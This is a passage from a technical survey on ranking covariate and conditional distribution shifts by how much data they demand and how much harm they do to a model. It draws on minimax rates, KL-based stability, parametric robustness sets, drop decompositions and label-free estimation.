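These results also describe the hardest shift with a given bound, and other shifts with the same bound can be much easier. Suppose the deployment inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and only 1% of the training inputs fall there, also uniformly. The density ratio is 100, and only a hundredth of the training examples are useful. Now suppose the training inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the deployment inputs are uniform on [0, 0.01]. The density ratio at deployment inputs is again 100, and so is its second moment, but training inputs are as dense there as anywhere else. A method that uses only nearby examples is almost unaffected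 by this shift. The transfer exponent is 0 for both shifts because it ignores constant factors.

### One family of shifts, three measures

Suppose deployment inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and training inputs have density (γ+1)x^γ, which falls to zero at x = 0. The ball of radius h around 0 has probability h^(γ+1) in training and h in deployment, so the ratio of training to deployment probability is h^γ. No other ball of radius h has a smaller ratio, up to a constant factor, so the transfer exponent is γ.

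The density ratio is w(x) = x^(−γ)/(γ+1). Its second moment under P equals its average under Q:

E_P[w²] = E_Q[w] = (1/(γ+1)) ∫₀¹ x^(−γ) dx = 1/(1 − γ²) for γ < 1

For γ ≥ 1 the integral is infinite.

To find ρ_h, we split the deployment inputs at x = h. Inputs below h have total probability h, and the ball around each has training probability of about h^(γ+1), so together they contribute about h^(−γ). Inputs above h contribute about h^(−1) times the integral of x^(−γ) from h to 1. The sum grows as h^(−1) if γ < 1 and as h^(−γ) if γ > 1, so a is the larger of 1 and γ.

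None of these measures gives the exact rate for this family when γ is large, because a learner can do better by using a different radius at each input. It should average over a larger region where training inputs are sparse. The error at x is then about (m x^γ)^(−2s/(2s+1)), except below x₀ = m^(−1/(2s+1+γ)), where the best radius is larger than x. A fraction x₀ of deployment inputs fall below this threshold, each with an error of about x₀^(2s), so they contribute about x₀^(2s+1) to the average error. This contribution dominates, and slows learning, only if γ exceeds 1 + 1/(2s). The result agrees with minimax rates that *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) quotes from a recent preprint.

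The table gives the exponents for s = 1, where an exponent of 0.5 means that the error is proportional to m^(−0.5).

| γ | Second moment of w | Exponent from γ | Exponent from ρ_h | Exact exponent | Increase in data for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shift) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 32 times |
| 1.25 | Infinite | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 32 times |
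| 2 | Infinite | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 46 times |
| 4 | Infinite | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 215 times |

All three measures rank these shifts in order of γ, apart from ties, but they overstate how much training data the shifts demand to different degrees. At γ = 1.25, the second moment is infinite even though the shift does not change the rate.

The exponent from γ is sometimes accurate. The shift from a square to a line also has a transfer exponent of 1, and its error is proportional to m^(−0.5). Every deployment input on the line has few training inputs nearby, whereas with the density 2x only those near zero do.

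### Opposite rankings

Ma and colleagues point out that a shift can have a small second moment and an infinite transfer exponent. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed with mean zero and a variance of 1 in training and 1.5 in deployment. The second moment is 1.15, close to its value of 1 without a shift. But as a ball of fixed radius moves away from zero, the ratio of its training probability to its deployment probability shrinks toward zero, so no constant C works, whatever the value of γ.

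The second moment ranks the bell-curve shift as mild and the shift at γ = 2 in the table as infinitely bad, while the transfer exponent ranks them the other way round. Both measures are valid because each gives an upper limit on the data needed under its own assumptions about the functions. An infinite value only means that the corresponding theorem gives no useful rate, so we can't tell which shift demands more data by comparing a finite value of one measure with an infinite value of the other.

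### Inputs without a limit

Zamolodtchikov notes that the transfer exponent and the growth rate of ρ_h become infinite when inputs are unbounded. This limits both measures, although it doesn't happen for every unbounded distribution. For exponentially distributed inputs, ρ_h is infinite even without a shift, because every unit of length in the tail adds the same amount to the average.

His alternative is the transfer function E_Q[p(X)^(−t)], where p is the training density. It is large when many deployment inputs fall where p is small. Let τ be the threshold of t above which the transfer function is infinite. A larger τ means an easier shift. Up to logarithmic factors, the minimax error for Hölder functions without deployment labels is proportional to m^(−τ) if τ is below the usual exponent 2s/(2s+d), and otherwise the shift doesn't affect the rate.

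For example, if the training density is 2e^(−2x) and the deployment density is λe^(−λx), then τ is λ/2, and a smaller λ means a heavier tail in deployment. With s = d = 1, a shift to λ = 1.5 does not slow learning, even though the density ratio is unbounded. The exponent falls from 2/3 to 1/2 at λ = 1 and to 1/4 at λ = 0.5. With an exponent of 1/4, reducing the error to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much data.

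The theory requires every ball of radius h ≤ 1 centered at x to have probability within a constant factor of p(x)h^d. Exponential and Pareto distributions meet this condition, but bell curves and the densities (γ+1)x^γ do not. Zamolodtchikov's results therefore don't settle the disagreement between the second moment and the transfer exponent.

Learning a whole function can be harder than estimating a single average, such as the deployment risk of a fixed model. Viel (2026), in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, studies an estimator of this risk that matches each unlabelled deployment input to its nearest training example and averages the losses at the matched examples. The method relies on the model's expected loss changing smoothly with the input. With s = 1 and at most two dimensions, the mean squared error of the estimate is proportional to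 1/m, plus a similar term for the number of deployment inputs. The main conditions are that the second moment of w and E_Q[p(X)^(−1/2)] are finite.

In the exponential example, both conditions hold when λ > 1. At λ = 1.2, the shift slows learning but not the estimation of a fixed model's risk. Viel also proves a lower bound for shifts that satisfy only a weaker condition, which replaces p with p^c, where c < 1, in the integral that defines the second moment. Under this condition, no estimator can guarantee a squared error that falls faster than m^(−c), up to logarithmic factors, however smooth the function is.

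### The best possible linear regression

For linear regression, we can rank individual shifts more precisely. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the minimax error for any pair of covariance matrices, up to a constant factor. The result assumes that the true coefficients lie in a known ellipsoid and that the learner knows both covariance matrices, which it could estimate from unlabelled inputs.

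Suppose the two matrices have the same eigendirections, with training variances λᵢ and deployment variances rᵢ, and the squares of the true coefficients sum to at most 1. The lower bound is then

max over f of Σᵢ rᵢ / (1/fᵢ + mλᵢ/σ²)

where σ² is the noise variance and the numbers fᵢ are non-negative and sum to at most 1/π². We can think of fᵢ as the learner's initial uncertainty about coefficient i in a difficult problem. The data reduce this uncertainty faster when λᵢ is large. To reach the bound up to a constant, Liu and colleagues multiply a version of the least-squares estimate by a matrix that shrinks it. They find the matrix by solving a convex optimization problem.

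The ranking of two shifts can change as m grows. With very little data, the best learner predicts zero, and its worst error is the largest deployment variance in any direction. With plenty of data, the error approaches the least-squares value, which is proportional to Σ rᵢ/λᵢ. Suppose the training inputs have a variance of 1 in a strong direction and 0.01 in a weak one. Under shift A, deployment inputs vary only in the strong direction, with a variance of 10. Under shift B, they vary only in the weak direction, with a variance of 1. With very little data, shift A is worse, because its error can be as high as 10, compared with 1 for shift B. With enough data, shift B is worse, because its error is about 100σ²/m, compared with 10σ²/m for shift A.

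Liu and colleagues also derive rates for families of shifts. Suppose the i-th training variance is λᵢ = i^(−2) and the family allows deployment variances up to a constant times λᵢ^(1+u). Bounded density ratios correspond to u = 0, and negative values of u allow more variance in directions with little training variance. Under the same limit on the coefficients, the error is proportional to m^(−2/3) for u = 0 and m^(−1/3) for u = −0.5, apart from logarithmic factors. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train large models, reaches these rates with suitable settings, even though it does not use the covariance matrices.

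The model learns the directions roughly in order of their training variance, so adding data may help little at first. If the deployment variance is the same in the first ten directions, the error bound barely falls until there are about 1,000 examples, and then it drops quickly. A shift that looks severe in a small experiment may therefore rank much lower with more data.

### When deployment labels change the ranking

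Suppose the learner also has m_Q labelled examples from deployment. In Kpotufe and Martinet's classification setting, with s = d = 1, m training examples are equivalent to about m^(3/(3+γ)) deployment examples. A million training examples are then equivalent to a million deployment examples if γ is 0, about 32,000 if γ is 1 and 1,000 if γ is 3. These figures and the examples below omit constant factors.

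Deployment labels can't reverse the order of shifts that differ only in γ, because the smaller γ always gives the larger total, but they can make the differences negligible. With 100,000 deployment labels, the totals for γ = 1 and γ = 3 are 132,000 and 101,000, so the two shifts are almost equally hard.

Kpotufe and Martinet also give a procedure that, without knowing γ, selects which deployment inputs to label. It selects an input only if too few of its nearest neighbours already have labels. With high probability, it selects none if the pool of deployment inputs is smaller than about m^(d/(d+γ)), which is 1,000 for a million training examples and d = γ = 1. In that case, labels only start to matter much once there are about 32,000 of them, so the guarantee does not rule out unnecessary labelling when the pool is between these two sizes.

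Training and deployment examples can also complement each other. In the exponential example with λ = 1, Zamolodtchikov's rates give an error of about 0.001 for either a million training examples or 32,000 deployment examples alone, but 0.0003 for both together. The training examples are denser near zero and the deployment examples are denser in the tail, so a learner can rely on each set where it is better. Choosing the better of two separately trained models would miss this gain.

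Deployment labels can also break ties between shifts. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (Wang, Deb and Mukherjee, 2025) considers deployment inputs that lie close to a smooth d-dimensional surface, while the training inputs fill all D dimensions. For instance, one person's handwritten digits may lie near such a surface within a large collection of images. Without deployment labels, the error at a given input is proportional to m^(−2s/(2s+D)), however close the inputs are to the surface.

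With deployment labels, the distance t from the surface matters. If t is small enough, the error is the same as for inputs exactly on the surface:

(m^((2s+d)/(2s+D)) + m_Q)^(−2s/(2s+d))

Above a threshold value of t, the error is (m + m_Q t^(d−D))^(−2s/(2s+D)). For a two-dimensional surface in ten dimensions (d = 2, D = 10), with s = 1, a million training examples (m) and 1,000 deployment labels (m_Q), the threshold is about 0.17. Without the labels, the error is 0.10 on either side of the threshold. The labels reduce it to 0.03 below the threshold but only to 0.096 at t = 0.5, a threefold difference.

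The order can even reverse when the deployment distributions have different dimensions. Suppose the training inputs fill a square, with a density proportional to the distance from its left edge. One shift makes the deployment inputs uniform on the right half of the square, and another makes them uniform on the left edge. A ball of radius h has a training probability of about h² around a point in the right half and about h³ around a point on the edge. Balancing bias against variance as before, with s = 1, gives errors of (m + m_Q)^(−1/2) for the right half and (m^(3/5) + m_Q)^(−2/3) for the edge.

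| Deployment labels (with a million training examples) | Error, right half | Error, left edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0040 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0017 |
| 100,000 | 0.00095 | 0.00045 |

The order changes at about 28,000 deployment labels. With fewer labels, the learner depends on the training data, which are sparse near the edge. With more, it can learn mostly from deployment examples, and learning a function on a line takes fewer examples than learning one on an area.

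## Which parts of a shift do a given model the most harm?

The previous section compared shifts by how much data the best possible learner would need. People who already use a model need to know which changes would harm it and, if its accuracy has fallen, which changes caused the drop.

Shifts are easiest to rank by harm when each one is fully described. Suppose a hospital may use its model at a site with twice as many patients over 80 or at a site with half as many smokers, and nothing else differs within these groups. The hospital can reweight its own labelled patients to match each site and compare the model's average loss on the two. The methods below are for cases where people do not know exactly what will change or what has changed.

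### The smallest shift that causes a given harm

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, start from the highest risk that a user would tolerate. The stability of a model is the smallest KL divergence of any shift that raises its risk to this threshold, y:

stability = min over Q of KL(Q, P), where E_Q[R(X)] ≥ y

They argue that people can judge an acceptable error rate or financial loss more easily than an acceptable divergence.

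To find the smallest such shift, take a number t ≥ 0 and multiply each training probability P(x) by exp(t R(x)). Rescaling these products to sum to one gives a new distribution, P_t. For any Q, the definition of KL divergence then gives

KL(Q, P) = t E_Q[R(X)] − log E_P[exp(t R(X))] + KL(Q, P_t)

The last term is never negative, so any shift with a risk of at least y has a divergence of at least ty − log E_P[exp(t R(X))]. If we choose t so that the risk under P_t is y, P_t reaches this minimum.

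For model f and a risk threshold of 0.205, t is 3.07. The smallest shift that raises f's risk to 0.205 changes the probabilities of a, b and c from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.35, 0.24 and 0.41, and has a size of 0.114 nats. Shift 1 raises f's risk to the same level but is larger, at 0.124 nats, because it takes probability from a but not from b. Any covariate shift smaller than 0.114 nats, including shifts 2 and 3, leaves f's risk below 0.205. A larger shift may still be harmless.

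Model g's stability at the same threshold is only 0.031 nats, partly because its risk is higher to begin with. But Shift 1 does less harm to g than to f. Each model's stability depends on the shift that is worst for that model, so we can't use it to predict which model a particular shift will harm more.

Namkoong and colleagues estimate stability from labelled examples by finding the t that maximizes ty − log E_P[exp(t R(X))], with a sample average in place of the average over P. Apart from logarithmic factors, no estimator has a better worst-case rate for the distributions they study, whose losses have gamma-like tails. With n examples, the estimate's error falls as n^(−1/2) if the threshold is less than twice the gamma distribution's average, but only as n^(−1/4) if it is four times the average. This slowdown affects unbounded losses, such as the cost of waiting in a queue, but not error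 rates.

A model's stability also depends heavily on what can shift. If inputs and labels can both shift freely, each example's 0–1 loss is either 0 or 1, so stability depends only on the model's training error rate. For f, whose error rate is 0.135, stability would be 0.019 nats. If only the share of a can change, while b and c keep their relative frequencies, f's stability is 0.39 nats.

Namkoong and colleagues therefore let the user choose a set of variables Z that may shift, and hold fixed the distribution of everything else given Z. They train a second model to estimate the average loss at each value of Z. In one experiment, they used a 2015 US health survey to predict whether people on low incomes had recently visited a doctor. The models used 396 variables, but only ten core ones, such as education and employment, could shift. The threshold was an error rate of 0.44, about three times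 that of the most accurate model.

| Model | Error rate in 2015 (%) | Stability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (gradient-boosted trees) | 14.87 | 0.638 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03 | 0.965 |
| Random forest | 15.29 | 0.709 |

In later years, LightGBM's performance fell substantially, while that of the other two models held steady. LightGBM had relied too heavily on the number of home visits by health professionals, which changed a lot over time. The stability measure correctly identified LightGBM as the most fragile model, but it also ranked logistic regression well above the random forest, though the two performed similarly in later years. Namkoong and colleagues suggest that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons.

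### Shifts in named mechanisms

The smallest harmful shift may be unrealistic, because it increases the frequency of every input on which the model does badly, regardless of what those inputs have in common. In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) ask the user to name the mechanisms that may change. A mechanism is the distribution of one variable given the variables that influence it, such as how likely a doctor is to order a test given the patient's condition.

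In one example, half of all patients have a disease, and doctors order a laboratory test for 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. A model predicts the disease from the test result and whether the patient was tested. If the testing policy changes, the chance that an untested patient has the disease changes too. The shift therefore affects both the distribution of the model's inputs and the distribution of labels given those inputs, so it is not pure covariate shift.

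Thams and colleagues describe the change as a number δ added to the log-odds of testing (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a test). The table gives the results for a model that has learned the original probabilities exactly. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct diagnosis.

| δ | Sick patients tested | Healthy patients tested | Loss | Approximate loss |
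|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 27% | 5% | 0.692 | 0.754 |
| 0 (no shift) | 73% | 27% | 0.538 | 0.538 |
| 0.3 | 79% | 33% | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 0.600 | 0.649 |

A little more testing helps, but a large change in either direction does harm. Less testing is worse because the model wrongly treats the absence of a test as a sign of health. If testing rates for sick and healthy patients could change separately and without limit, the worst policy would be to test every healthy patient and no sick ones. Thams and colleagues consider this implausible, so they limit the size of δ.

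The last column comes from an approximation that uses only training data:

risk(δ) ≈ risk(0) + δG + ½δ²H

When one variable W shifts in this way, G is the average covariance between W and the loss, given the variables Z that influence W. H is the same average covariance, but with (W − E[W|Z])² in place of W. For a small shift, the density ratio is about 1 + δ(W − E[W|Z]), so applying the earlier covariance formula for harm to this shift gives the term δG. Here G is −0.026 and H is 0.082.

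If several mechanisms can shift, δ and G become vectors and H becomes a matrix. An efficient algorithm can then find the δ of limited length with the highest approximate risk. Reweighting the training data for each candidate δ and searching for the worst one directly is slower, and the estimates are unreliable when some weights are large. The table shows that the approximation becomes less accurate as δ grows, but in this example it still identifies the worst shift with δ between −2 and 2.

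Thams and colleagues tested both searches on a classifier that predicted gender from synthetic images of faces. They let the log-odds of attributes such as baldness and lipstick shift, using 31 parameters in total and limiting the length of δ to 2. Across 100 simulated validation sets, the shifts found with the approximation lowered accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for those found by direct reweighting, and were more harmful in 96% of cases. In a typical result, the share of older women who were bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, and the share of young women wearing lipstick fell from 92.4% to 86.8%.

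The method requires the user to have recorded every variable that may shift. It places no further restriction on the original mechanism for yes-or-no and categorical variables, but continuous variables must follow certain families of distributions, such as the Gaussian. Thams and colleagues warn that the worst case will be too optimistic if the user leaves out an important change.

### Features that a model can tolerate shifts in

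Someone deploying a four-legged robot might ask whether new payloads or new terrain will cause it more trouble. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues, 2023) gives a partial answer to such questions: models better tolerate shifts in features whose effect on the label is simple.

They study regression in which the average label is a function of a simple feature u plus a function of a complex feature v. Let e be the model's excess risk in training, and e_u the part of it that comes from errors in the function of u (leaving out errors that v can predict). Let ν_uv be the largest density ratio for the two features together, and ν_v the largest ratio for v alone. They prove that

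excess risk in deployment ≤ 2(ν_uv e_u + ν_v e)

Suppose e is 0.01, e_u is 0.0005, ν_uv is 20 and ν_v is 1.5. The standard bound, ν_uv e, is then 0.20, and the new one is 0.05. A large shift in u does little harm here because the model has learned u's effect accurately. This accuracy is the main thing to prove, because u and v may be correlated, and errors about one could then affect the other. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the complexity of v's function has only a small effect on how fast the model learns u's. They assume that the additive form is correct and that the class of functions for v is rich enough to compensate for errors in u's function that v can predict.

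Simchowitz and colleagues also tested deep networks on synthetic data, images and imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy a demonstrator's actions. The networks consistently tolerated shifts in simpler features better. They measured simplicity by how well a model generalized within the training distribution, so the idea can be used before deployment. But simplicity doesn't guarantee that a model will tolerate a shift. The number of home visits is a single count, yet LightGBM relied on it too much and was misled.

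### Splitting a past drop between inputs and labels

Once a model's performance has fallen, labelled deployment data can help to explain why. The method of Cai and colleagues compares the old and new losses only on inputs that are reasonably common both in training and in deployment. They define a shared distribution S, whose probabilities are proportional to P(x)Q(x)/(P(x) + Q(x)), and write the harm as

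(E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

As before, R_P and R_Q are the model's expected losses under the old and new label distributions. The first term is large if inputs common to both distributions are harder for the model than typical training inputs. The middle term is the harm from conditional shift. The last term is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

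To estimate the terms, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs. With equal numbers of each, they weight every training example by the classifier's estimated probability that it came from deployment, and every deployment example by the estimated probability that it came from training. The weighted average losses then approximate averages over S. These weights lie between 0 and 1 before rescaling, so they are easier to work with than density ratios, which can be very large.

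The terms suggest different remedies. In one test, Cai and colleagues trained an employment model only on people aged 25 or younger. It was 66% accurate on the general population, and they attributed the drop mainly to unfamiliar inputs. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When young people were merely over-represented in the training data, more of the harm came from the first term, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

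The drop from West Virginia to Maryland was different because Cai and colleagues had deliberately left education out of the data, and people in Maryland tend to be more educated. The decomposition correctly attributed a substantial part of the drop to conditional shift, and adding education to the model raised its accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%.

Suppose shift 1 occurs and f's error rate on c also rises from 0.40 to 0.50. The harm is 0.11, and how much of it we attribute to each of the two changes depends on the method we choose.

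| Method | Harm from inputs | Harm from labels |
|---|---|---|
| Change inputs first, then labels | 0.070 | 0.040 |
| Change labels first, then inputs | 0.090 | 0.020 |
| Shared distribution S | 0.082 | 0.028 |

None of these is wrong, because the higher error rate on c matters more when c is more common, so part of the harm comes from the two changes together. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that other shared distributions are possible and that the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary, but they report that their qualitative conclusions don't depend much on the choice of S.

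### Dividing the drop among variables

A hospital that knows only that the inputs changed does not know which diagnoses to investigate. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) first splits the drop in performance by changing the inputs and then the labels, as in the first row of the table above. It then measures how much each variable matters to each part.

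One way to find the most harmful parts of a shift is to consider a hypothetical partial shift that involves only some variables. A partial shift in the inputs gives the chosen variables their new distribution, while the other inputs depend on them as before. A partial shift in the labels adjusts the old probability of each label using only the chosen variables. A set of variables is important if its partial shift reproduces the changes in performance that occurred in different groups of patients. Average performance isn't enough to identify these variables, because a shift that helps young patients and harms old ones can leave the average the same.

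A variable's importance is its Shapley value, which is the average gain in explanatory power from adding it to each possible set of other variables, with equal weight given to each set size. Feng and colleagues estimate these values from random samples of the sets, correct for the bias that machine-learning estimates introduce, and give confidence intervals. Their method doesn't need a causal graph, but the density ratios must be bounded and the estimates accurate enough. The values measure explained variation, so they don't divide the lost percentage points of accuracy among the variables.

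A model for predicting whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days was 70% accurate on general patients and 53% accurate on heart-failure patients. The drop came mainly from covariate shift. Nearly every variable had a significantly different average in the two groups, so comparing averages did not help identify which variables mattered most. The two with the highest estimated importance were diagnoses of drug-induced or toxic conditions and diagnoses of mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians at the hospital found this plausible, since over 80% of its heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use. With 3,750 patients in each group, the confidence intervals were too wide to determine which of the two mattered more.

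More recent work looks for specific groups or causes. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has suffered an unacceptable drop in performance, and then which variables could explain it. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) uses Shapley values to trace an alert back through the systems that supply a model's data. For credit-risk models, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) checks first for a change in the mix of borrowers and then for covariate shift, and attributes any remaining deterioration to a change in the relation between borrowers' features and outcomes. As in the example with f, the order of these steps can affect how much harm each one explains.

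A software fault can also change the recorded inputs. If a system starts recording missing ages as zero, the age distribution shifts although the patients are the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces both population changes and data faults on older labelled data to estimate the model's current performance and how much a repair would improve it. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates.

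### How often conditional shift dominates in tabular data

A ranking of covariate shifts has limited use if most of the harm comes from changes in the labels. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined whether it does, using five tabular datasets from the US census and traffic records. They compared pairs of places or periods and used the method of Cai and colleagues to split the drop in a gradient-boosted tree model's accuracy.

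In 169 pairs, accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Conditional shift accounted for more than half of the drop in 87% of these pairs, and for more than 60% of the drop in 70% of them. The paper's introduction gives a different figure, saying that 80% of the drops were mainly due to conditional shift, and doesn't explain the difference. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because variables are missing from the data, as education was in Maryland. They expect conditional shift to be less common with images and text, where the input usually contains most of the information needed to determine the label.

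Feng and colleagues also studied one of Liu and colleagues' pairs of states, which provides a check on the methods. A model trained in Nebraska to predict public health insurance lost 16.5 points of accuracy in Louisiana, and Liu and colleagues attributed 62% of this loss to conditional shift. For the same task, Feng and colleagues used a neural network, whose accuracy fell from 84% to 66%. They also found that conditional shift was the main cause, and identified annual income as by far the most important variable.

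Covariate shift can still dominate. When the insurance data came from 2010 and 2017 instead of two states, accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and conditional shift accounted for only 13% of the drop. Liu and colleagues also created an artificial shift from younger to older Californians. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and none of the drop was due to conditional shift. The 87% figure covers large drops, mostly from shifts between places, and many of the pairs come from the same few datasets. It does not measure how often conditional shift dominates in other kinds of data or in milder shifts.

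### When are two changes the same size?

To find out which variable a model is most sensitive to, we have to compare changes of equal size in different variables. There is no single correct way to decide which changes are equal in size, and the choice can reverse the ranking.

Suppose 1% of a hospital's patients have a rare infection, and a model's error rate is 50 percentage points higher for them than for other patients. Half of the patients are women, and the error rate is 6 points higher for women than for men. If we add 1 to the log-odds of each attribute, the share of patients with the infection rises to 2.7% and the share of women rises to 73%. The first change raises the model's overall error rate by 0.8 points and the second by 1.4 points, so the shift in the share of women does more harm.

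If we instead require the two changes to have the same KL divergence, the change in the infection rate becomes the more harmful one. It has a divergence of about 0.0097 nats, and a change of that size can only raise the share of women to 57%, which adds just 0.4 points to the error rate. Thams and colleagues measure size by log-odds in their image experiment and Namkoong and colleagues by KL divergence, so the two approaches could give different answers about which variable is more dangerous.

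Conditional shifts have the same problem. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, one variable's effect on the log-odds of the label fell from 2 to 0.8, and another's fell from 0.4 to −0.4. The first change is larger, but the second explained more of the change in the model's performance. Feng and colleagues compared their method with four others on this simulation, and each of the five ranked the variables in a different order. They then updated the model using the top one, two or three variables from each ranking, and the model performed best with the variables their own method chose.

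*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) measures covariate and conditional shift on the same scale. It mixes the two datasets and measures how much information an example's inputs give about which dataset it came from, then how much more information the label adds. These two amounts sum to the total difference between the datasets. Like the distances discussed earlier, they do not depend on any model's losses, so comparing them does not show which shift harms a given model more.

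For decisions about deployment, comparing changes that are about equally likely is more useful. If the share of women has never differed by more than 2 points between the hospital's sites, a change of that size would add only 0.12 points to the error rate. If the infection rate has ranged from 1% to 5%, a change within that range could add 2 points. The method of Thams and colleagues lets users account for this by setting wider limits for some changes than for others.

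## Can shifts be ranked without labels from deployment?

People who run a model often have the deployment inputs but no labels, as when a hospital has a patient's measurements but may wait months for a confirmed diagnosis. They can still use labelled training data to rank shifts by harm if only the inputs have changed and every kind of deployment input also occurs in training. But no method can guarantee a correct ranking if the relation between inputs and labels may have changed too.

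### Reweighting labelled training data

Under covariate shift, harm is an average over the training distribution, so we can estimate it from labelled examples of that distribution. The model must not have trained on these examples. With n examples and density ratios w(x), the importance-weighted estimate is

estimated harm = (1/n) Σᵢ (w(xᵢ) − 1) × ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

If the density ratios are correct, the average of this estimate over random samples is exactly the harm. Under the 0–1 loss, its variance is

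(E_P[(w(X) − 1)² R(X)] − harm²)/n

With 1,000 labelled examples, the standard error for model f is about 0.009 under shift 1, where the harm is 0.07, and about 0.004 under shift 2, where the harm is 0.01. We can rank the two shifts by using the same examples for both and weighting each loss by the difference between the two density ratios. This estimates the difference in harm, 0.06, with a standard error of 0.009. With only 100 examples, the standard error would be 0.03, which is still small enough to get the order right most of the time.

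Large density ratios make the estimate much less precise. Suppose 0.1% of training inputs and 10% of deployment inputs come from patients with a rare condition, and the model is wrong on half of them. The density ratio is 100, and these patients contribute 0.05 to the deployment error rate. A sample of 1,000 training examples contains one such patient on average, and 37% of samples contain none. Each mistake on one of these patients adds 100/1,000 = 0.1 to the estimated error rate, so their estimated contribution is either 0 or at least twice the true value. Its standard error is 0.07. Reducing this to 0.01 would take about 50,000 labelled training examples, but only about 500 labelled deployment examples.

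More generally, if the loss lies between 0 and B, the variance of the estimated deployment risk is at most B²(χ² + 1)/n, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. This divergence is a poor guide to how much harm a shift does, but it limits how imprecise the estimate of that harm can be. The divergence is infinite in the earlier example of a bell curve and one twice as wide, and if the model keeps making mistakes in the tails, the variance of the estimate is infinite too.

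Capping the weights reduces the variance but can change the ranking. With a cap of 10, the patients with the rare condition would add only 0.005 to the estimated error rate instead of 0.05. A shift that adds 0.02 through moderate density ratios would then wrongly rank as more harmful.

We usually have to estimate the density ratios as well. We can do this with a classifier like the one Cai and colleagues train to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a probability p(x) that x came from deployment, the estimated density ratio is p(x)/(1 − p(x)). When p(x) is close to 1, a small error in it changes the ratio a lot. For example, a p(x) of 0.99 gives a ratio of 99, and 0.995 gives 199.

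### The same inputs with different labels

Now suppose the labels may also have changed. Model f predicts that all patients of type b are healthy, and in training it is wrong about 10% of them. After shift 2, two cases are possible:

- 10% of type b patients are still ill. Shift 2 does a harm of 0.01, which is less than the 0.07 from shift 1.
- 40% of type b patients are now ill, perhaps because of a new disease that does not affect the recorded measurements. The risk of f after shift 2 is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.295, so the harm is 0.16, which is more than the harm from shift 1.

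The training data and the deployment inputs are the same in both cases. Any method that uses only these must give the same ranking in both, so it is wrong in one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the method would still rank shift 1 as worse with the same probability in both cases, and so would be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

Under covariate shift, the argument also applies to deployment inputs that never occur in training, because the training data can't be used to measure the model's loss on them.

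We can recover part of the ranking if we know a limit on how much the labels can change. If label changes alter the risk after each shift by at most 0.02, they alter the difference between two shifts by at most 0.04. The difference was 0.06, so shift 1 is still worse for f. Setting such a limit requires outside knowledge, such as how much the relation between inputs and labels has varied between hospitals in the past.

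*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) states that covariate shift is the only kind of shift that people can identify without labels. Strictly, covariate shift means that the inputs change while their relation to the labels stays the same, and without labels people can confirm only the change in inputs.

### The fall in average confidence

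A classifier usually gives each class a probability and predicts the class with the highest one, which is called its confidence. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right on about 80% of the inputs where its confidence is 0.8. A calibrated classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy, and we can calculate average confidence without labels.

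Modern neural networks are often overconfident, so Guillory and colleagues use the difference of confidences, which is average confidence on the original distribution minus average confidence in deployment. Suppose a model has an average confidence of 0.90 but an accuracy of 0.85 on the original distribution, and its average confidence in deployment is 0.80. Average confidence alone predicts a deployment accuracy of 0.80. The difference of confidences predicts that accuracy will fall by 0.10, to 0.75. This prediction is correct if the model is equally overconfident on both distributions.

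Guillory and colleagues also fitted a linear regression that predicts the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence, using images with synthetic changes, such as added noise, that keep their original labels. They then used it to predict the accuracy of 12 ImageNet classifiers on natural shifts, including sketches, artistic renditions and video frames, without using labels from those shifts. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 23 percentage points on the natural shifts. Regressions based on the fall in confidence had an error about 46% lower than other methods. Regressions based on distances did worse on these shifts than average confidence with no regression.

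Ranking shifts requires less than predicting accuracy. If a linear regression predicts the fall in one model's accuracy from the fall in its confidence, any positive slope ranks the shifts in the same order as the fall in confidence does. That ranking is correct as long as a larger fall in confidence goes with a larger fall in accuracy.

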